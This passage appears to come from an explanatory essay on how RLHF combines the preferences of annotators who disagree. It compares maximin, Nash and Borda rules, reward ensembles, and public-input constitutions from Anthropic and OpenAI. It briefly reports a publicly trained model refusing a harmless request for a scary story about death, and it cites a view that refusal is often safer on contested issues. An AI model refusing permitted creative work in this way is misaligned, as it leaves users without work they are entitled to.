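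The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both. No answer can satisfy both groups when one wants a chatbot to take a side on gun control and the other wants it to stay neutral.

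The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. With two groups of equal size, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, the latter being worse than guessing. The clustering method sorted every simulated annotator into the right group after four rounds.

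GPT-4 then judged how often each trained policy beat the original Tulu2-7B. On one of three datasets, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, compared with 55% and 45% for a pooled policy trained on the ten-to-one data. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the MaxMin reward models from an even split of users, so a pooled policy trained on an even split is the fairer comparison. MaxMin still had a higher win rate than that policy for all six groups in the three datasets, by 8 percentage points for one group and no more than 3 for the other five. The test used only 50 prompts.

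Park and colleagues go further and learn a reward model for each person. Few annotators judge enough pairs to train a whole model, so the models share most of their parameters. One network turns every response into a short list of features, and each annotator has their own weights on those features. In a version that needs less data from each annotator, each cluster of annotators shares a set of weights. With more clusters, the models can fit people's preferences more accurately, but each cluster has less data.

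Park and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five most active annotators in a public dataset and 5,373 training comparisons from each. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, both the personal models and a version that grouped the annotators into two clusters predicted unseen choices significantly better than a pooled model. This was a favourable case because each annotator supplied an unusually large amount of data, and the test measured reward models, not the policies trained on them. For the welfare formulas, they combined separate scores for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than scores from people who disagreed, and they offer sample outputs as results.

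Small groups usually supply the least data, which affects how well their reward models work. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare function earlier, when dividing a limited budget of human feedback among types of user. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the estimated benefit of each label, so the quality of the division depends on how accurate those estimates are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that personalization and MaxMin-RLHF make the aggregation rule more explicit, but warns that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

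### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Maximin depends on which group is worst off, and Bradley-Terry scores can't show that. Only differences between scores matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so a developer can add a constant, say 2, to both of the minority's scores in the example without contradicting any comparison. The minority now scores P at 2.0 and Q at 2.6, and still prefers Q to P 65% of the time. But the lowest score for P is now 1.0 and the lowest for Q is 0.7, so maximin switches to P. The Nash product also switches to P, by 2.0 to 1.82. Only the average still makes the same choice, because the constant raises both responses' averages equally.

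This ambiguity exists separately for every prompt. In practice, the starting parameters, the training data and any penalty on large scores will settle it by accident, much as pooled training does with disagreement. The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares the learned scores directly, without first putting them on a common scale. In a theorem linking their formula to another way of pooling opinions, Park and colleagues assume that everyone's scores have the same lower bound, which amounts to assuming that everyone's worst case is equally bad.

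A defender of the proposal can reply that the developer should choose a zero point and announce it. But several zero points seem reasonable, and they lead to different winners.

| Zero point | Majority's scores for P and Q | Minority's scores for P and Q | Maximin picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first given | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.6 | Q |
| Minority's scores raised by 2 | 1.0, 0.7 | 2.0, 2.6 | P |
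| Each group's best response is zero | 0.0, −0.3 | −0.6, 0.0 | Q |
| Each group's worst response is zero | 0.3, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.6 | Tie |

Setting each group's best response to zero makes maximin easy to interpret, because it then minimizes the largest sacrifice any group makes. Nash's theory of bargaining instead measures gains over a fallback outcome. Park and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues, in a paper from the same year, considered a version that subtracts each person's lowest score before multiplying. With only P and Q, both products are zero, so the method needs a third, worse response. Suppose the developer adds R, which nobody would choose. If both groups score R at −1, Q wins by 2.72 to 2.00. If the minority instead scores R at −9, P wins by 18.0 to 16.3. The minority then loses the response it prefers because it strongly dislikes R, even though R was never going to win.

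Even with the zero point fixed, the gaps between scores reflect how a group's members divide, not how strongly they feel. The minority's gap of 0.6 between Q and P means that about 65% of its choices favour Q. If 95% did, the gap would be about 3, and Q would win even under averaging. In the running example, all nine annotators who put B first rank the three responses identically, so a reward model fitted to them alone would have no finite best-fitting scores without a regularization penalty. Clustering makes this worse because it deliberately groups people who agree. A group can therefore appear to have strong preferences just because its members agree, or weak ones because they are divided.

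Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid the zero-point problem in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* by comparing how well the model predicts each group's choices. They train the policy directly on comparisons and give extra weight to groups with a high loss. Constants added to the rewards cancel out of this loss.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 data points per country. Compared with the same training without the extra weights, their method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. They say the method offers little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn. They also warn that concentrating on the worst group may lower average performance,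 and offer a setting to control this trade-off.

However, a high loss may not mean that a group is badly served. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, no model can bring the loss below about 0.69 per comparison, while the loss for a unanimous group can fall almost to zero. Training could therefore keep favouring the divided group when there is nothing left to learn from it. The method also includes the group's name in the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each country. The method determines which groups training emphasizes most, but not which answer everyone should get if there can be only one.

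Maximin also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues describe a case in which annotators divide 100% between two answers, and the rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the results. One person gives the first answer 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. If everyone is honest, the first answer ends up with 33%. If the dissenter claims 87% instead, it ends up with the 60% that person wanted, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose using taxes or adjusted pay to charge annotators for the effect of their reports on everyone else, and prove that honesty is then each person's best strategy. But an honest annotator with unusual views could also lose money, which would tend to drive away the people the method is meant to protect.

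### Who draws the groups

Maximin's choice can depend on how the 23 annotators are grouped. If a group's score for a response is the average number of Borda points its members give it, each of the three responses wins under some grouping.

| Groups | Lowest score for A | Lowest score for B | Lowest score for C | Maximin picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those who put A first (8), B first (9) and C first (6) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | C |
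| The four who rank A, B, C; the other 19 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 | B |
| The four who rank A, B, C; the four who rank A, C, B; the other 15 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | A |

The average weighted by group size picks C every time, because moving people between groups doesn't change their points. Under maximin, four annotators with the same ranking can veto C if the developer counts them as a group, and have no special power otherwise. Maximin's protection for minorities therefore gives them a reason to seek recognition as groups. Clustering takes the choice of groups away from lobbyists, but the developer still chooses the number of clusters, and the third grouping differs from the second only in having one more cluster.

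People within a group can also disagree, and the group's reward model still aggregates their comparisons implicitly. Only the aggregation between groups is explicit. In the example with P and Q, a gap of 0.3 means that 57% of the majority's choices favour P. If these percentages reflect different people, then out of every 100 people, about 34 in the majority group and 13 in the minority group prefer Q. Nearly three-quarters of those who prefer Q are therefore in the majority group, whose score counts in favour of P.

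Declared groups are especially prone to this. For each survey question, Ramesh and colleagues treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other answer as the rejected one. The second most popular answer in Egypt could therefore influence what the model learned about Egypt only as an example of what to avoid.

One reply is that groups can be made smaller, even down to a separate model for each person, which leaves less room for disagreement within each group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, doubt that this solves the problem. Very small groups may not provide enough data to train a reliable model, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Grouping people also requires their preferences to be consistent across contexts. Two annotators might agree about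 medical advice but disagree about poetry, so no single grouping would fit both topics.

### Reward ensembles without groups

Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models without assigning anyone to a group. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to one. This *ensemble* is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the models that score the first one higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the neutral answer about gun control, the models that score it higher should have 60% of the total weight.

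The developer fits the first model to the shares of votes, then fits each additional model to the remaining errors, readjusting the weights every time. The method requires several judgments on each pair, but no record of who made which judgment. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of annotators, so a small ensemble can be enough in theory.

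Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model whose preference is counted as a vote of 100% to 0%, and the gains faded after about six. This comparison is lenient on the ensembles, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent a 60–40 split with a small gap in scores. Halpern and colleagues ignore the size of the gap because policy training mostly follows the order of the scores, which is reasonable when training strongly favours high scores.

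The models in an ensemble need not correspond to anyone's actual views. If 2 annotators ranked A, B, C; 6 ranked A, C, B; 11 ranked B, C, A; and 4 ranked C, A, B, all three majority contests would come out exactly as they did with the original 23 annotators. An ensemble with these four rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the original annotators, yet it would contain no model for the two who rank C, B, A, and it would rank B first too often. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to rank the options or choose the best of several if first places matter.

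They also address the worry that one of the models might represent an extreme viewpoint. They prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population while keeping the ensemble fairly well calibrated. This would help keep out views that nearly everyone rejects, but the test measures only how unusual a view is, so it could also exclude a harmless minority with distinctive tastes.

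### One policy or several

Much of the conflict between P and Q disappears if each group can have its own model. The majority gets P, the minority gets Q, and the average score is 0.92, higher than for either response alone, and no group scores below 0.6. In the running example, all 23 annotators could have their first choice. On this view, developers often don't need maximin because they don't have to choose a single response for every group.

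Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward model in the ensemble and suggest three ways to use them. The system can collect an answer from every policy and show the user the whole range or a merged version. It can pick the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared. It can also choose a policy at random according to the weights, which keeps answers varied across many users and suits creative work. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims for "population-proportional alignment".

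Separate policies cost more to train and run, and the system has to determine which one each user wants. They may also create echo chambers in which people hear only answers that suit their views. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, and say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than faithfully reflecting public disagreement.

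Some answers also affect people other than the user. If a group of users wants the chatbot to help them harass someone, giving that group its own model doesn't solve the problem, because the victim is outside the group. A developer who offers each group a different policy still has to choose one set of refusals for all groups, even though people disagree about what it should include.

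## The case for letting the public vote on principles

A developer who has to choose one set of refusals for everyone could let the public help write it. People would vote on written principles, such as "a chatbot should admit its mistakes." A language model would then judge responses by the winning principles, so voters wouldn't have to compare responses.

Principles seem easier to vote on than pairs of responses because there are far fewer of them. A voter can read several dozen in one sitting, and each one applies to prompts nobody has thought of yet. People who didn't vote can read the list too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles let the public understand and debate a model's values, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque.

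Another argument for a public vote is fairness. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than for the true moral theory. People who dislike a principle may still accept it if the process that produced it gave no one an arbitrary advantage.

### Collecting the statements

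Huang and colleagues tested the proposal from start to finish in a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They used a survey company to recruit a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the country's adult population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race because they relied on the company's demographic data. They also admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

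The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers started the list with 21 examples, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic already used to train its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

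Moderators cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used *group-aware consensus*, a formula from the developers of Polis. The platform first places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. In this case it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score of a statement $s$ is

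$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

where $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated share of group $g$ that agrees with the statement. With two groups, the score is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both agree.

This formula is an explicit aggregation rule with the same form as the Nash product, but it uses shares of agreement instead of reward scores. This removes the arbitrary zero point, because a share of zero means that nobody in the group agrees. Each group counts once, whatever its size.

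Suppose 65% of voters belong to the larger group and 35% to the smaller one, roughly as in the experiment, and they vote on two statements, S and T.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| T | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

S has more supporters, but T scores higher because its support is even. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so T would have entered the constitution and S would not. Even if everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, it fails if 28% of the smaller group, or about one in ten of all voters, disagree or pass. If the same number of people disagreed or passed in the larger group instead, the score would be about 0.85.

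*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule but, like maximin, it protects only minorities that count as groups. Fifty people who reject a statement could bring its score close to zero if they formed their own group, but inside the larger group of 708 they would lower that group's agreement by only 7 percentage points.

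Group-aware consensus also tends to leave out whatever people disagree about. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups reached no consensus on either, so the constitution omits both and gives no guidance on that conflict. It does tell the model to choose the response "that is most acceptable", which leaves the model to work out what is acceptable.

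Huang and colleagues take the votes as a sign of common ground. On their index of polarization, where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. Some of this agreement may only reflect vague wording. For example, one principle on the final list favours the response with "the most good qualities", which few people are likely to oppose.

### Turning votes into training data

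The votes ranked the statements but did not determine how many to keep. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The cut-off was slightly above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed. The team then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions for comparing responses, which gave a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's version. The public constitution emphasises objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

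The rewording could change what a statement required. One of the opening examples, that the AI should not be threatening or aggressive, became a principle telling the model to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". Someone who agreed with the original may have wanted a limit that most responses easily respect. Under the new version, the model must also compare two polite responses and favour the milder one.

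Huang and colleagues trained their model with *Constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. For each comparison, a language model sees a prompt, two responses and a principle from the constitution, and picks the response that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model, which then guides the policy as in ordinary RLHF. The principles governed only the training on harmful prompts. For helpfulness, the developers still used human annotators' comparisons.

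This method brings back implicit aggregation. Suppose a constitution has 23 principles that rank A, B and C as the 23 annotators do in the running example. If the developer draws each principle equally often and fits one reward model to all the choices, the Borda theorem applies and C comes first. Even though the public chose the principles by a stated rule, a Borda count that nobody chose would settle the conflicts between them.

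Overlapping principles then work like extra votes for the same idea. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to prevent this, but at least eight of the 75 principles still concern truth, honesty or factual accuracy, while only one concerns disability. Participants voted on whether to include each idea, not on how much it should count. The researchers acknowledge that people probably care about some principles more than others, and they mention the alternative of drawing principles more or less often according to their consensus scores.

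### How the public model performed

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's existing constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
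| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A 22-point gap means that raters chose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the gap as only just statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because the paper's text describes the result as harmlessness but the table labels it harmfulness.

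The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. On a test based on opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The result is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

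None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues offer sample conversations as evidence that it did, but say they lack a direct measure. *C3AI* (2025) says that research on Constitutional AI in general had not yet investigated how far a trained model follows a specific principle. The experiment gives good evidence that a developer can train a model on public principles without reducing its general ability, but much weaker evidence that the trained model does what the public voted for.

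### OpenAI's approach: from cases to rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people influenced some changes to it that February. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a project that worked in the opposite direction from Collective Constitutional AI. Participants judged responses to particular prompts, and OpenAI tried to infer from their judgments how the rules should change.

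The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants had to read English but could give their explanations in their native language.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI also notes that it had earlier trained the model on data related to human preferences, which could inflate the agreement.

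OpenAI then tried two ways to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the document, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted the chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI focused on preferences that many participants shared, and it describes no formula like group-aware consensus to protect dissenting groups.

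OpenAI staff decided which proposals to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted change, which concerned political content for a broad audience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company did not adopt proposals about tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI points out that participants judged single responses without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at particular people. This is a fair point, since someone ranking four answers cannot see what a campaign could do with a million. But staff still had the final say on politics and sex, two of the subjects on which participants and the Model Spec disagreed most. OpenAI did not show participants the final wording to check whether it matched what they had meant.

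### Discretion in applying principles

Halpern and colleagues point out that writing a constitution is itself a problem of combining preferences, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict. In the gun control case, an annotator who prefers the answer that takes a side can cite the principle of being "most grounded in facts", while one who prefers the neutral answer can cite the principle of reflecting "all sides of a situation". Both principles are in the public constitution, and each annotator could have voted for both. Their disagreement would appear only when someone applied the principles to an actual response.

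The public model's answers show how such conflicts can turn out. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model said plainly that it was not. When they asked whether climate change was real, the model first said that it did not make such judgments, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real. No participant had voted on when facts should take priority over balance. The model also declined to tell a very scary story about death, which Huang and colleagues connect to a principle favouring the "least scary" response. The people who agreed with that principle may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction. The researchers chose prompts to bring out differences between the two models, so these examples can't show how common such surprises are.

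The team openly left trade-offs between principles to the model, and acknowledged that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. The team also had to use discretion in moderating statements, choosing the cut-off, and merging and rewording the remaining ones. To limit that discretion, several people did the merging independently and then resolved their differences. The team also published the votes and the code, so a critic can repeat the selection with a different cut-off. The model's discretion is harder to check because it consists of a very large number of separate choices between responses.

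One reply is that a constitution can rank its principles. The Model Spec similarly gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and the higher level wins in a conflict. The public could vote on the ranking too. However, a ranking with a few levels can't settle a conflict between principles on the same level, and a strict ranking of all 75 would let a trivial difference on the first principle outweigh a large difference on the second.

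Another reply accepts that principles are incomplete and supplements them with decisions about specific cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters did not foresee. The Model Spec therefore includes sample prompts with good and bad responses, and explains how to handle some conflicts between rules. For example, the chatbot should be polite but not tell white lies. This makes discretion in applying the rules more visible, and the public could vote on the examples as well as the rules.

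### Letting the public write criteria for each case

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explored that possibility in *CoVal*, using data from OpenAI's study. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things the chatbot should avoid. They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

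People disagreed about these too. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter version of the dataset with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager's question, this version left out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. It is easier to apply, but, like group-aware consensus, it can produce agreement by dropping the point in dispute. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

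For the full version, Hitzig and colleagues had to choose another aggregation rule. For each criterion a response meets, it earns points equal to the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 is also worth 10 points, because nobody else had the chance to rate it and the fourth root of 1 is 1. They state the rule openly, say it may not be the best one, and published the data partly so that others could try alternatives.

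The researchers tested the scores on new responses to 140 prompts, with 982 participants. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores matched the participants' collective ranking more often, for about three-quarters of the pairs. The researchers built that ranking by averaging each response's position across participants, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Criteria written by the public can therefore predict collective preferences fairly well, but the test uses Borda's way of combining preferences as its standard of success.

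### Who decides in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains at length the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic now thinks a model needs to understand the reasons behind its values to act well in unfamiliar situations. The announcement says outside experts and earlier Claude models gave feedback on the text, but mentions no public vote. The new format may be harder to vote on, since it is easier to agree or disagree with a one-line statement than with pages of connected reasoning.

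OpenAI gives the public a more regular role, but its staff still make the decisions. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of employees from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of proposals, along with problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy and new products. In its 2025 study, OpenAI said that public input was less likely to change a rule the higher its level of authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

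In another 2026 post, about training models on beneficial traits, OpenAI says that deciding which values AI systems should embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Neither company's account commits it to following a public vote, so these votes are advisory for now. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that even a representative panel probably has authority over developers only if the developers consent to it. But OpenAI published the data from its study, so outsiders can compare the company's rules with participants' preferences and ask it to explain the differences.

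## The case for keeping the pooled reward model

Most of the alternatives still fit a reward model at some stage, so a developer might reasonably ask whether the pooled model needs replacing.

No published work seems to defend the pooled reward model in every respect. The arguments for it come from an economist who favours the Borda count, theorists trying to explain why RLHF works so well, and researchers who study how people label data. Several of these people would change the method in other ways. A developer could also claim the right to decide how its product behaves, which would make the choice of voting rule much less important.

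### When most annotators agree

Pooling is sound estimation if annotators mostly agree and the exceptions are mistakes. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that two labellers chose the same response about 73% of the time. If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, about 84% would prefer one response and 16% the other, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. At that rate, the 23 annotators in the running example would split roughly 19 to 4. They are far more divided than that, since two picked at random agree about a pair only half the time.

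When splits are that lopsided, the choice of voting rule matters little. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and more than two-thirds of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and more than two-thirds prefer $a$ to $c$. Ranked pairs, instant runoff and the Borda count then all pick $a$. Ranked pairs does so because $a$ is the Condorcet winner. More than a third of annotators must rank $a$ first, so instant runoff can't eliminate it in the first round, and it wins the second. Under the Borda count, $a$ earns more than 4/3 points per annotator, while $b$ and $c$ each earn less than 4/3, with less than 1/3 from beating $a$ and at most 1 from beating the other.

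If more than two-thirds of annotators agree on every pair of responses, the majority preferences can't form a cycle. A consistent ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the majorities behind those preferences can't average more than two-thirds. Longer cycles are ruled out too, because each contains a cycle of three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the annotator pool grows, but that can only hold when annotators are more evenly divided.

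The guarantee for the Borda count weakens as the number of responses grows. It requires majorities above three-quarters with four responses and above eight-ninths with nine, the most that OpenAI asked a labeller to rank. The 73% agreement rate may also combine easy cases with divided ones. The rate would be the same if labellers agreed completely on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. OpenAI also chose its labellers partly for how closely their judgments matched its researchers', which probably raised the rate.

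### Telling mistakes from differences

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the annotators in the minority made a mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation. Only random variation averages out as the developer buys more labels.

Some disagreements clearly aren't mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a manual analysis of 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over how to organize an answer, over personal taste, and over whether the chatbot should refuse a request. They often disagreed even when both responses were refusals. The sample contained only disagreements, so it can't be used to estimate how common these conflicts are.

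Researchers also distinguish error from disagreement in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes filtering out logically inconsistent labels and modelling the remaining variation as uncertainty about a response's score. It defines valid disagreement as variation that leaves "the core preference relationship" intact, which doesn't seem to cover two people who prefer opposite answers about gun control. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects to discarding all disagreement as error but concedes that telling the two apart "remains a practical challenge".

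*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference, and that researchers should check what the labels measure before, or while, they improve how they use them. If half the labels on a difficult question are guesses, a better voting rule will mostly combine guesses in a different way. That is a reason to fix the labelling first, and the paper explicitly says that developers need not abandon RLHF. But the same problem undermines the idea that pooling recovers a shared truth, because guesses carry no information about it.

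### The Borda count as a deliberate choice

Where people do disagree, a developer could defend the pooled model's usual rule on its merits. Harvard economist Eric Maskin gives the most developed argument for it in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes that the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this condition is too strict because it makes a rule ignore evidence of how strongly people feel.

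If someone ranks $z$ between $x$ and $y$, the gap between $x$ and $y$ is probably larger than if $z$ lay above or below both. Maskin proves this for expected gaps, assuming nothing distinguishes the options in advance. He therefore lets the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ also depend on how many options each person places between them. Combined with several milder conditions, such as treating all voters and all options equally, this leaves the Borda count as the only possible rule. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups.

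This argument explains why C beats B in the running example, although 13 annotators prefer B and only 10 prefer C. The Borda count gives double weight to the four annotators who rank A between the two, all of whom prefer C, so C leads by 14 to 13. A developer could give this explanation to the 13 annotators who prefer B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 even though most people put blue first, a result the paper calls counterintuitive. On Maskin's reasoning, however, the two who placed green between red and blue probably care more about the choice between those colors than the three who ranked them next to each other.

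In a reward model, however, the options in between come from a language model, which often produces paraphrases. In the earlier example, the 45 people who prefer Y place its inferior copy, Y′, between Y and X. The Borda count treats this as a sign that they strongly prefer Y to X, though it shows only that someone added a copy. A developer who expects paraphrases has no reason to assume that nothing distinguishes the options in advance. Maskin writes about elections and welfare economics, where near-copies are presumably rarer.

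A developer could also argue that Borda winners are broadly acceptable, though a common complaint is that they are bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this complaint to chatbots and suggests that models which feel like "the safe average" may do so partly because of the reward model's loss function rather than safety training. A company with many millions of users may want the safe average as its default, but that is a reason to adopt the Borda count openly rather than as a side effect of the loss function.

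A real reward model may also fail to follow the voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) says the Borda count has strong guarantees but is "arguably impractical for RLHF", because a reward model that only assigns weights to fixed features can't reproduce it. Such a model can even contradict a unanimous preference.

### Average usefulness

The most direct defence of using RLHF when users disagree is based on their average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, questioned whether methods built for a single set of preferences satisfy diverse users even on average. They measured this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average a method achieves. They found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, which measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value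 more.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the source of the responses that annotators compared and the model from which policy training starts. They show that, for RLHF with capped rewards, distortion in a representative case is proportional to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far the two sources differ. When the sources match, distortion is at most proportional to $\eta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

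A developer can come close to a match by collecting comparisons of the current model's own responses. Reusing comparisons from an older model or a public dataset weakens the guarantee. The result also concerns the average over all users, so it doesn't rule out a policy that serves a minority badly. "Optimal" means only that no other method does much better with the same comparisons, and users may still be far from the best possible outcome.

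### One label per pair

The Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner and violates several other standard requirements, yet RLHF works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because the data rarely have the form that causes these failures. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay one person to judge each pair.

Their theorem assumes that exactly one labeller compares each pair of responses, so every recorded preference is 100% to 0% and never a close split such as 12 to 11. The Borda count of a response is then the number of comparisons it won. The reward model gives the highest score to a response that won all its comparisons, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

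However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single annotator's judgment on each pair. Suppose the developer in the running example picks an annotator at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons 18% of the time, B 27% and C 28%. In the remaining cases, just over a quarter, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The theorem holds every time, but the winner depends mostly on who happened to judge which pair, so the model can reproduce the labels faithfully without faithfully representing the 23 people.

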